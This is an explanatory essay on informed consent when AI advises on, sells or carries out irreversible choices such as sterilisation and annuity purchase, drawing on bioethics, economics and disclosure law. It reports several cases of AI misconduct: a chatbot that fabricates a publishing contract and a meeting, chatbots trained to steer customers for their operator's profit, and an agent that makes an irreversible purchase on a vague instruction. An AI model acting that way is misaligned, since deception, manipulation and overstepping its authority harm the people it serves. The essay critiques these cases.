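# Informed consent to irreversible decisions recommended or carried out by AI

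## What informed consent is and where AI enters a decision

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives after learning the material facts, understanding them, and deciding without being controlled by others. A fact is material if it would matter to the person's decision. The idea comes from medicine and medical research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it became dominant during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent an absolute condition of research on human beings. Contract law and data protection law have their own, less demanding versions of consent.

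AI systems are now involved in all these kinds of decisions. Some read scans for doctors, others answer questions from patients and savers directly, and some are run by companies that profit from a particular answer. The stakes are highest when a decision is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its main effects, or that undoing them would be nearly as bad as the original harm.

### What consent does

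Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts into someone without permission commits a battery, but the same cut made with permission is treatment. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power magical in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes Hurd's best-known line, that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

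In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) treat consent as a waiver of certain rights for a particular act, which leaves the person's other rights in force. People also consent to an act as it is described to them, so the wording matters. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out an entire organ.

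One reason to give a lay person a veto over experts is protection, since patients usually know their own good and care about it more than the doctor does. The Stanford entry challenges this rationale by raising the possibility that patients will one day refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. If protection were the only reason for consent, a good enough prediction could replace the patient's answer. The autonomy rationale, dominant since the 1970s, avoids that conclusion because it gives the decision to the patient even when the patient decides badly.

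Autonomy does not fully explain the rules of informed consent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts. His refusal is not autonomous, yet doctors still may not force the operation on him. The conditions of informed consent, such as understanding, therefore apply to permitting a procedure but not to refusing one.

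### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually take informed consent apart into five elements:

- competence, the ability to make the decision in question
- disclosure of the relevant information
- understanding of that information
- voluntariness
- authorisation, which many writers simply call consent.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp discuss this list in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), a chapter of their history of the subject, but they reject it as a definition. A physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent with no disclosure at all. Disclosure is the usual way to produce understanding, and they blame medicine and malpractice law for confusing the two. The confusion was widespread. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 survey in which only 26 per cent of American physicians connected informed consent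 with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment.

By their own definition, a person gives informed consent when she meets four conditions: she has substantial understanding, is substantially free from control by others, acts intentionally, and authorises a professional to do something. They chose the word "substantial" because requiring full understanding would put consent out of reach, while accepting a signature alone would make it worthless.

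Competence is not part of this definition. It serves as a gatekeeping concept, used to distinguish people whose consent a professional should seek from those for whom someone else must decide. Competence depends on the task and the time. A patient may be able to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one, or be competent this month but not next.

Authorisation is easy to overlook. A patient who goes along with doctor's orders has assented to treatment without authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but in no way permits it. A person who authorises something uses her own authority to give someone else the right to proceed, and knowingly takes on responsibility for what follows.

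Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, gives a longer list of seven elements, which adds the recommendation of a plan and then a decision in favour of a plan. Under this list, the person has to understand the recommendation as well as the facts, which is harder when the recommendation comes from a model.

### Autonomous authorisation and effective consent

The consent described so far is what Faden and Beauchamp call autonomous authorisation. They distinguish it from a second meaning of informed consent, effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital, a regulator or a court. Consent can meet either definition without meeting the other.

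In their example, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin. She is well informed and has expected the choice for years, so her authorisation is autonomous. But the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her consent has no legal effect. Consent that is legally valid but not autonomous is more common. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not.

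A more recent case is trials that recruit from a standing group of patients. *TwiC or treat?* argues that participants can agree to each intervention and each use of their data without autonomously authorising their part in the trial. The same could happen in an app that asks users to agree to each step separately.

Faden and Beauchamp propose a comparative test for consent rules, which does not require institutions to guarantee autonomy in every case. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, blocks fewer of them on technicalities, and lets through fewer permissions that only look autonomous. The same test can be applied to any rule for AI-assisted consent.

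*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges their benchmark for clinical research. Philosophers of this school hold that consent is valid if the person asking for it has treated the other fairly and given them a real opportunity to understand. It would be harsh to blame a doctor because a patient ignored a clear explanation. The usual reply is that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought to explain it again, however good the first explanation was. That reply applies even more strongly to a chatbot's operator, because after forty messages the operator has a written record of what the person did and did not understand, which a busy surgeon rarely has.

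### Two invented cases

A 29-year-old woman asks a private clinic's chatbot about long-term contraception. She has no children and says she wants none. After a series of questions, the chatbot recommends sterilisation, an operation that blocks or removes the fallopian tubes, rather than an implant or a coil, which a nurse could later remove. It explains the operation, answers her questions and shows her an on-screen consent form, which she signs. The clinic earns more from the operation than from the implant. A surgeon will meet her on the day of the operation and will have the chatbot's summary.

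A 66-year-old man asks his pension provider's chatbot what to do with his £150,000 pension pot. It recommends the provider's own lifetime annuity, a contract under which the insurer keeps the pot and pays him an income until he dies. He could instead leave the money invested and draw on it as he needs it, or buy an annuity elsewhere. Some insurers would pay him more because he has a heart condition, but the chatbot does not ask about his health. He can accept the quote with one tap, and after any cancellation period ends, he cannot get the pot back.

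Each operator has a conflict of interest because it gains if the person chooses one particular option. Neither case requires the chatbot to lie or its recommendation to be wrong. She may be glad of the operation for the rest of her life, and he may live to 98 and end up much better off.

### Three practices that share the word

Faden and Beauchamp would call only the woman's decision a matter of informed consent. They confine the term to medicine and research, and observe that contracts and leases use phrases like "express written consent". They accept that one could stretch the term to cover any substantially autonomous authorisation. That wider sense is the useful one for comparing her case with his, though the law treats the two very differently.

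Medical consent has the strictest requirements. The clinic must disclose the material facts, although legal systems differ on whose judgment determines what is material. The patient must be competent and free from control by others. Ethics also requires that she understand the facts, though statutes do not always require this. She can change her mind up to the last moment, whereas someone who has signed a contract to sell a car rarely can.

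Assent to a contract depends on notice and outward conduct. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law, quoted in Weise (2025), *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the “Totality of the Circumstances”*, a standard term binds consumers who showed assent to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable opportunity to review it, whether or not they read it. The restatement's commentary says that procedures aimed at informed consent would benefit consumers relatively little, and relies on other safeguards, chiefly the power of courts to strike down unconscionable terms. McCoy (2025) agrees that the disclosures do not work, and adds that rewarding notice encourages firms to protect harsh terms by printing them in conspicuous fonts.

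American courts examine screens closely when they apply the test. In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), customers paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, and the terms of service enrolled them in a subscription at $46 to $60 a month. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold them to those terms because some screens gave too little notice and others failed to say which action would count as agreement. In an earlier case against the fitness company ClassPass, the notice referred to "signing up" while the button read "Continue", and that mismatch was enough to defeat assent. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a later ruling that found assent on a similar ClassPass screen, partly because of a heading at the top. None of these rulings depended on whether a customer had understood the terms. The man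 with the pension has more protection because financial regulators impose additional duties, but contract law alone would require little more than that he saw the notice and tapped the button.

The written rules on consent to data use look stricter. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Research practice is often looser. Since 2018, for example, American rules have let people who give blood in one trial authorise its use in any future trial. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) cites the privacy scholars Richards and Hartzog, who argue that effective consent needs infrequent requests and vivid risks, and neither condition is met online. Berzuk and colleagues note that people's choices about their data often don't match their stated preferences.

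A chatbot can handle all three practices in one window. When the woman taps "I agree" to open the chat, she may accept the clinic's terms and allow it to use her health data, but she has not yet consented to any procedure on her fallopian tubes.

### Five roles for AI

What AI does to consent depends on the job it has in the decision.

**Advising the professional.** Here software flags a finding or suggests a treatment, and a clinician decides. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) places such tools on a spectrum from reference databases to systems whose output nobody reviews. The clinician remains accountable as long as they review and endorse the output. Disclosure is the element of consent most at risk, because the patient hears the advice from a doctor and may never learn that software shaped it. Whether the doctor must say so is a question of disclosure law.

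Further along the spectrum, AI reads the scan without a clinician. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays. Its users value it because it needs no trained reader on site. In an early validation, it separated confirmed cases from controls with an area under the curve of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it errs, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. Brown and Yamoah base this on published accounts of the deployments and note that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region know.

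**Advising the person.** An AI adviser informs or recommends while the person decides. Symptom-checking chatbots on Ghanaian mobile networks work this way, and for some users the chat may be the main basis for deciding whether to see a doctor. This puts understanding at risk, because the person may not be able to tell how confident the system is or what it has failed to consider. The man with the heart condition, for example, cannot weigh a question that nobody asked him. Competence can also go unchecked. A nurse might notice that a caller is confused or in acute distress, but a chatbot has no such check unless the operator builds one.

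**Selling.** An AI persuader is an AI adviser that its operator has instructed or trained to bring about a particular choice. If the pension provider tells its chatbot to sell annuities, the man sees the same chat window as before, but his choice may be less voluntary. His choice remains his own if the chatbot persuades him with reasons and evidence he can assess, but not if it bypasses or corrupts his reasoning, though where the line falls is contested. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that tailors its pitch by reading a customer's face with high-speed cameras and searching their public social media, without any outward sign.

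Their evidence comes mostly from physical robots. People helped one robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it used a script matched to their cultural background. The same paper cites findings that people comply more with physical robots than with characters on a screen, so that figure can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests the closer case, a chatbot instructed to change people's opinions.

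**Explaining the decision and recording consent.** Using AI to explain a decision could improve consent. *Disclose with Care* (2026) cites earlier research in which conversational interfaces improved people's understanding of consent information, and a patient can ask a chatbot the same question five times without embarrassment. The risk is that the record will show understanding the patient doesn't have. If the clinic's system logs "patient confirmed understanding" because she ticked three boxes, the surgeon receives an effective consent even though she may have seriously misunderstood the decision. A full transcript would be better evidence of understanding than a signature, provided someone reads it.

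**Acting for the person.** An AI agent carries out actions, such as purchases, on someone's behalf, and the weak point is whether the person authorised them. Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make every decision about treatment. The Stanford entry reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket permission, and finds waivers that people can take back easier to accept. Once an agent has made an irreversible purchase, however, taking back permission can't undo it. Suppose the man tells an agent to "sort out my pension" and it buys the annuity. The Ninth Circuit's test is whether the consumer took an action that unambiguously shows assent to the terms, and here the software pressed the button. Whether he agreed to give up £150,000 then depends on what he meant by that instruction, which he typed before he had seen any quote.

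## How irreversibility raises the demands on consent

People can recover from most failures of consent. Someone who agrees to a contraceptive implant without understanding it can have a nurse remove it, and someone who misreads a subscription page usually loses only a month's fee. When a decision is irreversible, any misunderstanding has to be found before the person agrees, because finding it afterwards helps very little.

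### Physical, financial and personal irreversibility

Surgeons can sometimes reverse a sterilisation by rejoining the fallopian tubes, but not if both tubes were removed. Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, analysed national surveys and found that only 0.6 per cent of the women who wanted a reversal had had one. In vitro fertilisation bypasses the tubes and may still give some sterilised women a pregnancy. How irreversible the operation is therefore depends on which of its effects a woman later wants to undo and on what she can pay for.

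A financial decision is irreversible when a person commits money and cannot get it back. The OECD mentions equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that the owner cannot readily convert to another use. A lifetime annuity is similar for the buyer, but its irreversibility comes largely from the contract. Although no rule can restore a removed organ, an insurer could return the man's £150,000 if the terms or a regulator required it.

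Personal irreversibility is less familiar. Some choices, such as having a child or converting to a religion, often change the preferences by which the person will later judge them. A convert who leaves the religion still can't go back to being someone who never believed.

Declining or delaying can be irreversible too. If a man postpones cancer surgery, the cancer may spread. If the 29-year-old woman left the clinic with no contraception, she might have a child she did not plan, which is at least as permanent as the operation. It is therefore more useful to compare how much each option leaves open. She could have an implant now and still choose sterilisation later, but sterilisation would rule out most of the options an implant preserves. The difference is smaller in the pension case. The man can leave his money invested and still buy an annuity next year, but a fall in the market could shrink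 the pot in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversibility should make a decision-maker more cautious. Arrow and Fisher, who had the development of wild land in mind, showed that the chance of learning something before committing justifies this caution even without any dislike of risk. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

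Suppose an action brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 12 with probability 0.4. Acting now yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, so a person who could never learn more should go ahead. Now suppose she can wait, which brings a loss of 1 but reveals which result she would get. She then acts only if the result is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. If she could undo a bad result, reducing her total loss from 12 to 2, acting now would yield 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting.

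| | Good result (0.6) | Bad result (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no way back | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +9 | −1 | 5.0 |
| Act now, bad result can be undone | +10 | −2 | 5.2 |

The odds are the same in every row, and the first and third rows differ only in the size of the loss from a mistake. Acting now remains the better choice as long as undoing a bad result keeps the total loss below 2.5.

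Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the person waits. In the example, waiting without learning anything would yield 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the learning is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. The option value used in finance is the net advantage of keeping the choice open, which here is 5 − 1.2 = 3.8.

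The gap between 0.2 and 5 matters for consent because a delay in which the person learns nothing only leaves them worse off. If waiting revealed only some of the bad results in advance, it would have to reveal about 21 per cent of them to make up for the loss of 1 that it causes. Legal waiting periods set the length of a delay but do not guarantee that anyone learns anything during it.

Surgeons who find a small mass on a kidney can remove it or first take a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer. *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* reports on 58 patients who learned after the operation that their mass was harmless. While 29.3 per cent would have preferred a biopsy first, half said they would not. The information would have mattered for all of these patients, but they still disagreed about whether it was worth getting.

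If he waited, the man with the pension could find out within a week whether another insurer would pay him more because of his heart condition. A chatbot could make that inquiry quicker and cheaper, or it could close the sale before he thought to ask. The woman can also learn something by waiting, such as whether her wish not to have children is steady, but waiting at 29 will not show her what she will want at 40. The option value of waiting depends on learning the missing facts before deciding, and people can learn some facts only while living with the choice.

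### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She called one kind of very large decision "opting". Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, lists its features: the choice transforms the person, she cannot reverse it, she makes it in full awareness, and the alternative she rejected casts a "lingering shadow".

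Ordinary decision theory judges a choice by the chooser's own preferences. Opting, Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a major, irrevocable choice that transforms the chooser, changes those preferences, and it isn't clear whether the earlier or the later ones should count. She called it "a gamble on one's future self". She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy with an outcome his earlier self would have called a failure.

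She also argued that reasons always depend on a framework of values, so nobody can give reasons for choosing the framework itself. Ben-Menahem rejects this because people's convictions, unlike the axioms of a deductive system, can be revised. Many people have given up communism or life on a kibbutz after seeing where it led. This explains well how people change their minds, but it is less reassuring for an irreversible choice, because people see where the choice led only after they have made it and can't undo it.

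L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) gave the problem its current form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and changes her core preferences. Decision theory needs a value for each outcome, and the example above simply supplied +10 and −12. Paul claims that for some choices nobody can assign those values in advance, at least when the choice depends on what the new life will be like.

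Paul's main case is becoming a parent. On Paul's account, the woman at the clinic would be ruling out an experience she cannot assess. The argument doesn't support having a child either, since a woman who decides to become a mother is equally unable to assess the experience. It does favour options that postpone the choice. Ullmann-Margalit recommended small steps of this kind, such as living with someone before marrying them, and using an implant for several years would serve the same purpose.

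### Whether anyone can consent to such a choice

Paul applies the problem to medical consent through the case of a man blind from birth. As Villiger (2024) retells it in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, the man is a saxophonist whose music and whole way of living depend on touch and hearing, and he is considering retinal surgery that would let him see. A surgeon can tell him the risks of the operation, but nobody can tell him what sight will be like for him or how it will affect his playing. If informed consent requires him to understand how the possible outcomes bear on his own values, he apparently can't give it. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, conclude that the principle of informed consent is "unequal to the task" of guiding clinicians in such cases.

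Many philosophers think that testimony can fill much of the gap. If everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience that they cannot describe, it is rational to look without knowing what the experience is like. Villiger applies this argument to psychedelic therapy. A severely depressed patient cannot imagine the drug experience, but she knows that her present state is bad. She can also learn that pooled trials found remission in 45 per cent of patients, and that only 0.9 per cent of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University had negative symptoms after a session. She therefore has good reason to accept the therapy. Villiger warns that the figures come from small, closely supervised trials and may not hold elsewhere.

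That argument depends on the patient wanting to escape her current situation. It doesn't apply to the saxophonist, who likes his life. Villiger doubts that it covers most people who take psychedelics to stop smoking, and cites a study in which many of them later ranked quitting among the least important results of the treatment. The woman at the clinic is in a similar position to the saxophonist, since an implant would be enough to give her the contraception she came for.

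Paul also objects that relying on testimony is an inauthentic way to make a choice this personal. She thinks people should decide by values they have assigned themselves, rather than adopt the average verdict of strangers. Many patients would probably accept that loss of authenticity for a better chance of being well, but it is harder to accept when deciding whether to become a parent.

Another reply appeals to higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. A woman might not know whether she would enjoy motherhood and still know that she doesn't want to become someone who does. Paul's own solution also relies on a higher-order preference, because the person asks whether she wants to discover who she would become. But curiosity about one's future self seems a weak reason to have an operation. Higher-order preferences can also change. The man who feared becoming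 boring disapproved of his future preferences, acquired them, and then approved of having them.

The remaining reply is that people can consent to the uncertainty itself. An article on a BMJ blog, answering a sceptical argument about consent to abortion, holds that informed consent requires people to have the clinical facts, understand them and weigh them voluntarily, but has never required them to know who they would become. The bioethicists Smith and Sisti, whom Villiger discusses, add that people validly agree to marriages, jobs and house moves that they cannot fully imagine. Villiger answers that a relationship develops in stages, so either person can stop, and that people can leave a job or move back. These comparisons are therefore of little help in judging consent to a single irreversible event.

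Even so, consent to the uncertainty is the most workable reply. The definition of informed consent in the previous section requires substantial understanding, not foresight. A woman who understands that she can't know how she will feel at 40 understands something important about sterilisation. Her ignorance is a material fact, so an adviser who describes the result as more predictable than it is leaves her less informed.

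### Competence and the size of the stakes

If a mistake would be permanent, one response is to demand more of the person deciding. The bioethicist James Drane proposed this in the 1980s as a sliding scale. For a safe and plainly beneficial treatment, the patient need only be aware of her situation and go along with the proposal. When the benefits are doubtful or there are real alternatives, she must understand the options and choose between them. The strictest standard applies when her choice looks dangerous and contrary to reason. She must then appreciate what the decision means for her own life and give reasons that fit her values.

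Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). In their view, judging whether a patient is competent means balancing protection from harm against respect for the patient's right to decide. The more harm a choice seems likely to do, the more ability the patient needs before others must respect that choice. A patient may therefore be competent to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it.

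Mark Wicclair objected that a decision's riskiness is separate from its difficulty, since a deadly choice can be easy to understand and a trivial one complicated. To accept an operation for good reasons, a patient has to understand what would happen without it, and she needs the same knowledge to refuse. If the standard rises only when a doctor thinks the choice is harmful, the doctor can overrule patients while appearing only to assess them.

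In textbook cases, the sliding scale sets a high bar for refusing treatment. With sterilisation, the permanent harm would come from accepting treatment, so the scale requires more competence of a woman who agrees to the operation than of one who refuses it. A doctor who believes that young childless women should not be sterilised could then find such a woman incompetent because she asked for the operation. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, found more regret among younger women but still concluded that age alone must not bar anyone from sterilisation.

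A better rule would require the same decision-making ability for every choice, but require the assessor to be surer that the patient has it when the stakes are higher. A second conversation on another day would be reasonable before sterilisation but excessive before a blood test. Assessors would then take more care over irreversible choices, but their opinion of the choice would not set the standard.

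Both approaches need an upper limit on how much competence they require. Villiger points out that any acceptable theory of capacity must find most ordinary adults competent most of the time, and that even a variable standard could not sensibly exclude everyone, including physicians and judges. The saxophonist reasons as well as anyone, but there are limits to what he can understand beforehand, and a stricter competence test would not remove them.

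### How often people regret it

Researchers have studied regret after sterilisation more closely than regret after most other decisions. The United States Collaborative Review of Sterilization followed women from the time of their operations. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985) reported early results for 5,022 women, of whom 2.0 per cent regretted the operation after one year and 2.7 per cent after two. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) covered 11,232 women from the same project, who were interviewed for up to 14 years. Over that period, the cumulative probability of expressing regret was 20.3 per cent for women who had the operation at 30 or younger and 5.9 per cent for older women. The one-year figure is accurate, but a clinic that quoted it to a 29-year-old would badly mislead her about her chance of later regret.

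The larger figure doesn't describe her well either. Among women who were 30 or younger and had never given birth, the probability was 6.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 9.4). But Chiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in surveys from 2006 to 2019, where childless women were far more likely than mothers to want a reversal. Childless women made up less than 1 per cent of that sample, so the estimate is based on very few people. The earlier figure is also limited, because it comes from women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987, and the women who chose it then may have differed from those who chose it later.

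The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford entry discusses, describes this difficulty in general terms. Suppose that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't take 50 per cent as her own chance of calling it miraculous. The woman at the clinic has the same problem with the figures 20.3 and 6.3, and she may belong to a smaller group that nobody has counted.

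Rates of regret after sterilisation also depend on how regret is defined. Danvers and Evans found regret in 10.2 per cent of 1,549 women in national survey data, counting only those who had undergone a reversal or "definitely" wanted one. Chiang and colleagues included women who "probably" wanted one and found 21.3 per cent in 2022–2023, with the "definitely" group alone at 13.5 per cent. Both analyses rely on surveys that interviewed each woman once, and nearly 18 per cent of the sterilised women in the latest wave had no usable answer about reversal. Danvers and Evans found that women reported less regret as they got older. A cumulative figure counts anyone who expressed regret at a follow-up interview, including women who later stopped feeling it.

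Studies of other operations often use the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026), in *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, followed 419 men in Germany and Austria who had their prostates removed for cancer. A year later, the average score was only 9.0, but 54 per cent of the men who answered said their erectile function was worse than they had expected, and 23 per cent said the same of incontinence. Many had misjudged a major consequence of the operation but had little regret about their decision, perhaps because they would have chosen the operation anyway. Low regret is therefore poor evidence that patients understood what they were agreeing to.

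The measured rate of regret also depends on the threshold and the question used. In the kidney study, 27.6 per cent of the 58 patients scored above the usual cut-off for significant regret, although only 5.2 per cent agreed that they regretted their choice and all said they were satisfied with the decision. *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction* found some regret in 59 per cent of patients when it used the scale and in 37 per cent when it used a single question.

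Most of this research leaves out people who declined or waited. *Timing of ileocolic resection for Crohn's disease*, a survey of people who had part of the bowel removed, partly addresses this gap by including questions about timing. Patients who wished they had never had the operation, or had had it later, had a median regret score of 55, compared with 5 for those who wished they had had it sooner. The second group may have lost months or years to illness, but the regret questions were about the decision to have surgery, which they were glad they had made. A scale used this way reflects the harm of acting but misses most of the harm of delay.

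Regret does not show that consent was invalid. A woman may want a reversal because she has a new partner, and still think her earlier decision was sound. It is more worrying when she never knew the operation was permanent. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34 per cent of people who had reviewed the mandatory federal consent form still believed the operation was reversible.

### Whether AI makes deep uncertainty look like ordinary risk

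An AI adviser can give someone figures like these within seconds. Ji (2026) sees a danger in this in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji borrows Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting, in which a person slides into a new life through small steps or momentum. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of opting, such as a list of choices and a button, while the user drifts along a path that the system has made to look sensible. They do this partly by presenting radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty. Ordinary uncertainty is about which of several known outcomes will happen. Under radical uncertainty, the person does not yet know what the outcomes would mean to her, and a percentage can't supply that knowledge.

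Ji opens with the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems, invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. This case is mainly about fabrication, and accurate information would have prevented the harm. The argument is better illustrated by a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs it leads to. Even with accurate information about today's job market, the student could not know what that career will become.

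Ji identifies a plausible risk, but its size is unknown. The argument is conceptual, and Ji reports no experiment showing that people who consult AI become overconfident about choices of this sort. Doctors and leaflets also quote percentages, but chatbots may make the problem worse because they answer immediately and fluently, and can present a broad average as if it applied to "someone like you". A researcher could test this by asking people how sure they are of how they will feel in ten years, before and after a chatbot gives them a regret rate.

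Ji concedes that estimates are useful in ordinary decisions. Much of the man's annuity choice is ordinary. He doesn't know how long he will live, but insurers routinely price that risk, and a chatbot that asked about his heart would improve his decision. The argument is stronger for the woman, because the missing fact is what she will come to want.

One of Ji's remedies is "existential honesty", which requires the system to state what it cannot know, which values its recommendation assumes, and which alternatives it makes less visible. Another is to help people return to paths that earlier advice closed off, but after an irreversible decision this help would come too late to prevent the main loss. Existential honesty is easier to provide. The clinic's chatbot could give the woman the 6.3 per cent figure, explain that it comes from women who had the operation decades ago and that later surveys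 point the other way, and add that neither source can show what she will want at 40.

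## What a patient must be told, and whether that includes the use of AI

The law of disclosure governs whether the clinic must give the woman those regret figures or tell her anything about its chatbot. Over time, judges have asked what a reasonable doctor would say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would find significant. They developed all three standards with a human adviser in mind.

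### From medical custom to the patient's own concerns

In 1954 John Bolam, who had severe depression, signed a consent form for electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in London. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not warn him that the seizure might break his bones, although six other fractures had occurred at the hospital. During his second session, the convulsion drove both thigh bones through his pelvis. *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a history of the legal case by the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes how the expert witnesses disagreed about warning patients. One psychiatrist always warned them, while another feared that full details "may drive a patient away".

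The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Bolam lost the case. Under this rule, now called the Bolam test, a doctor could lawfully keep quiet about a risk as long as enough respectable colleagues did the same. In 1997 the House of Lords allowed courts to reject medical opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, but only in rare cases.

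In 1972, an American federal appeals court ruled in *Canterbury v. Spence* that the medical profession should not set the standard for what patients must be told. A surgeon had operated on a nineteen-year-old's back without mentioning the risk of paralysis. The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that expert witnesses would present their own opinions as one. It also held that deciding whether to tell a patient about risks is often not a medical judgment. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding about treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The doctor must cover the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment, but need not mention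 dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, or that the patient has already discovered.

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American jurisdictions are split roughly evenly between the older doctor's standard and the patient's standard. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so a doctor there could prescribe a drug recommended by an AI model without having to obtain informed consent.

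Britain kept the Bolam test for longer. In 1999 a diabetic woman, Mrs Montgomery, was expecting a large baby and told her doctor more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal birth. She had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. The doctor did not mention this risk because she believed most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was starved of oxygen during delivery and was severely injured.

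The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) replaced the Bolam test for advice about risk. A risk is now material if it meets either part of a two-part test. The first part closely follows the American test. Under the second, a risk is material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The court added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, since a patient's judgment of a risk also depends on what she hopes to gain and on her alternatives. A doctor cannot fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. A patient may decline to hear about the risks. A doctor may withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but may not do so to steer her choice.

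The second part of the test applies especially strongly when the adviser is a chatbot, because the clinic can see from the transcript what the patient cares about. If the woman typed that she might feel differently with another partner, the clinic could hardly argue that it had no reason to think the risk of regret would matter to her. The surgeon has only the chatbot's summary, which may omit that sentence, but must still take reasonable care that she knows the material risks, whatever the chatbot has told her.

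### Which alternatives the patient hears about

*Montgomery* also requires doctors to discuss "reasonable" alternatives, but leaves open who decides which are reasonable. The question arose in the case of Mr McCulloch, a 39-year-old man who went into hospital with chest pain. His cardiologist did not offer him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drug. Some doctors would have prescribed it, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

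In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected the family's claim and applied the Bolam test to how a doctor decides which treatments are reasonable. The judges imagined a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If a doctor decides that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of colleagues would agree, she need not mention the other six. She must explain all four, not only the one she recommends. According to the law report, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), the family's counsel had objected that a patient might then never hear about an option that another responsible doctor would support. The court preferred a rule that doctors could apply with some certainty, and did not want them to have to describe treatments they considered inappropriate.

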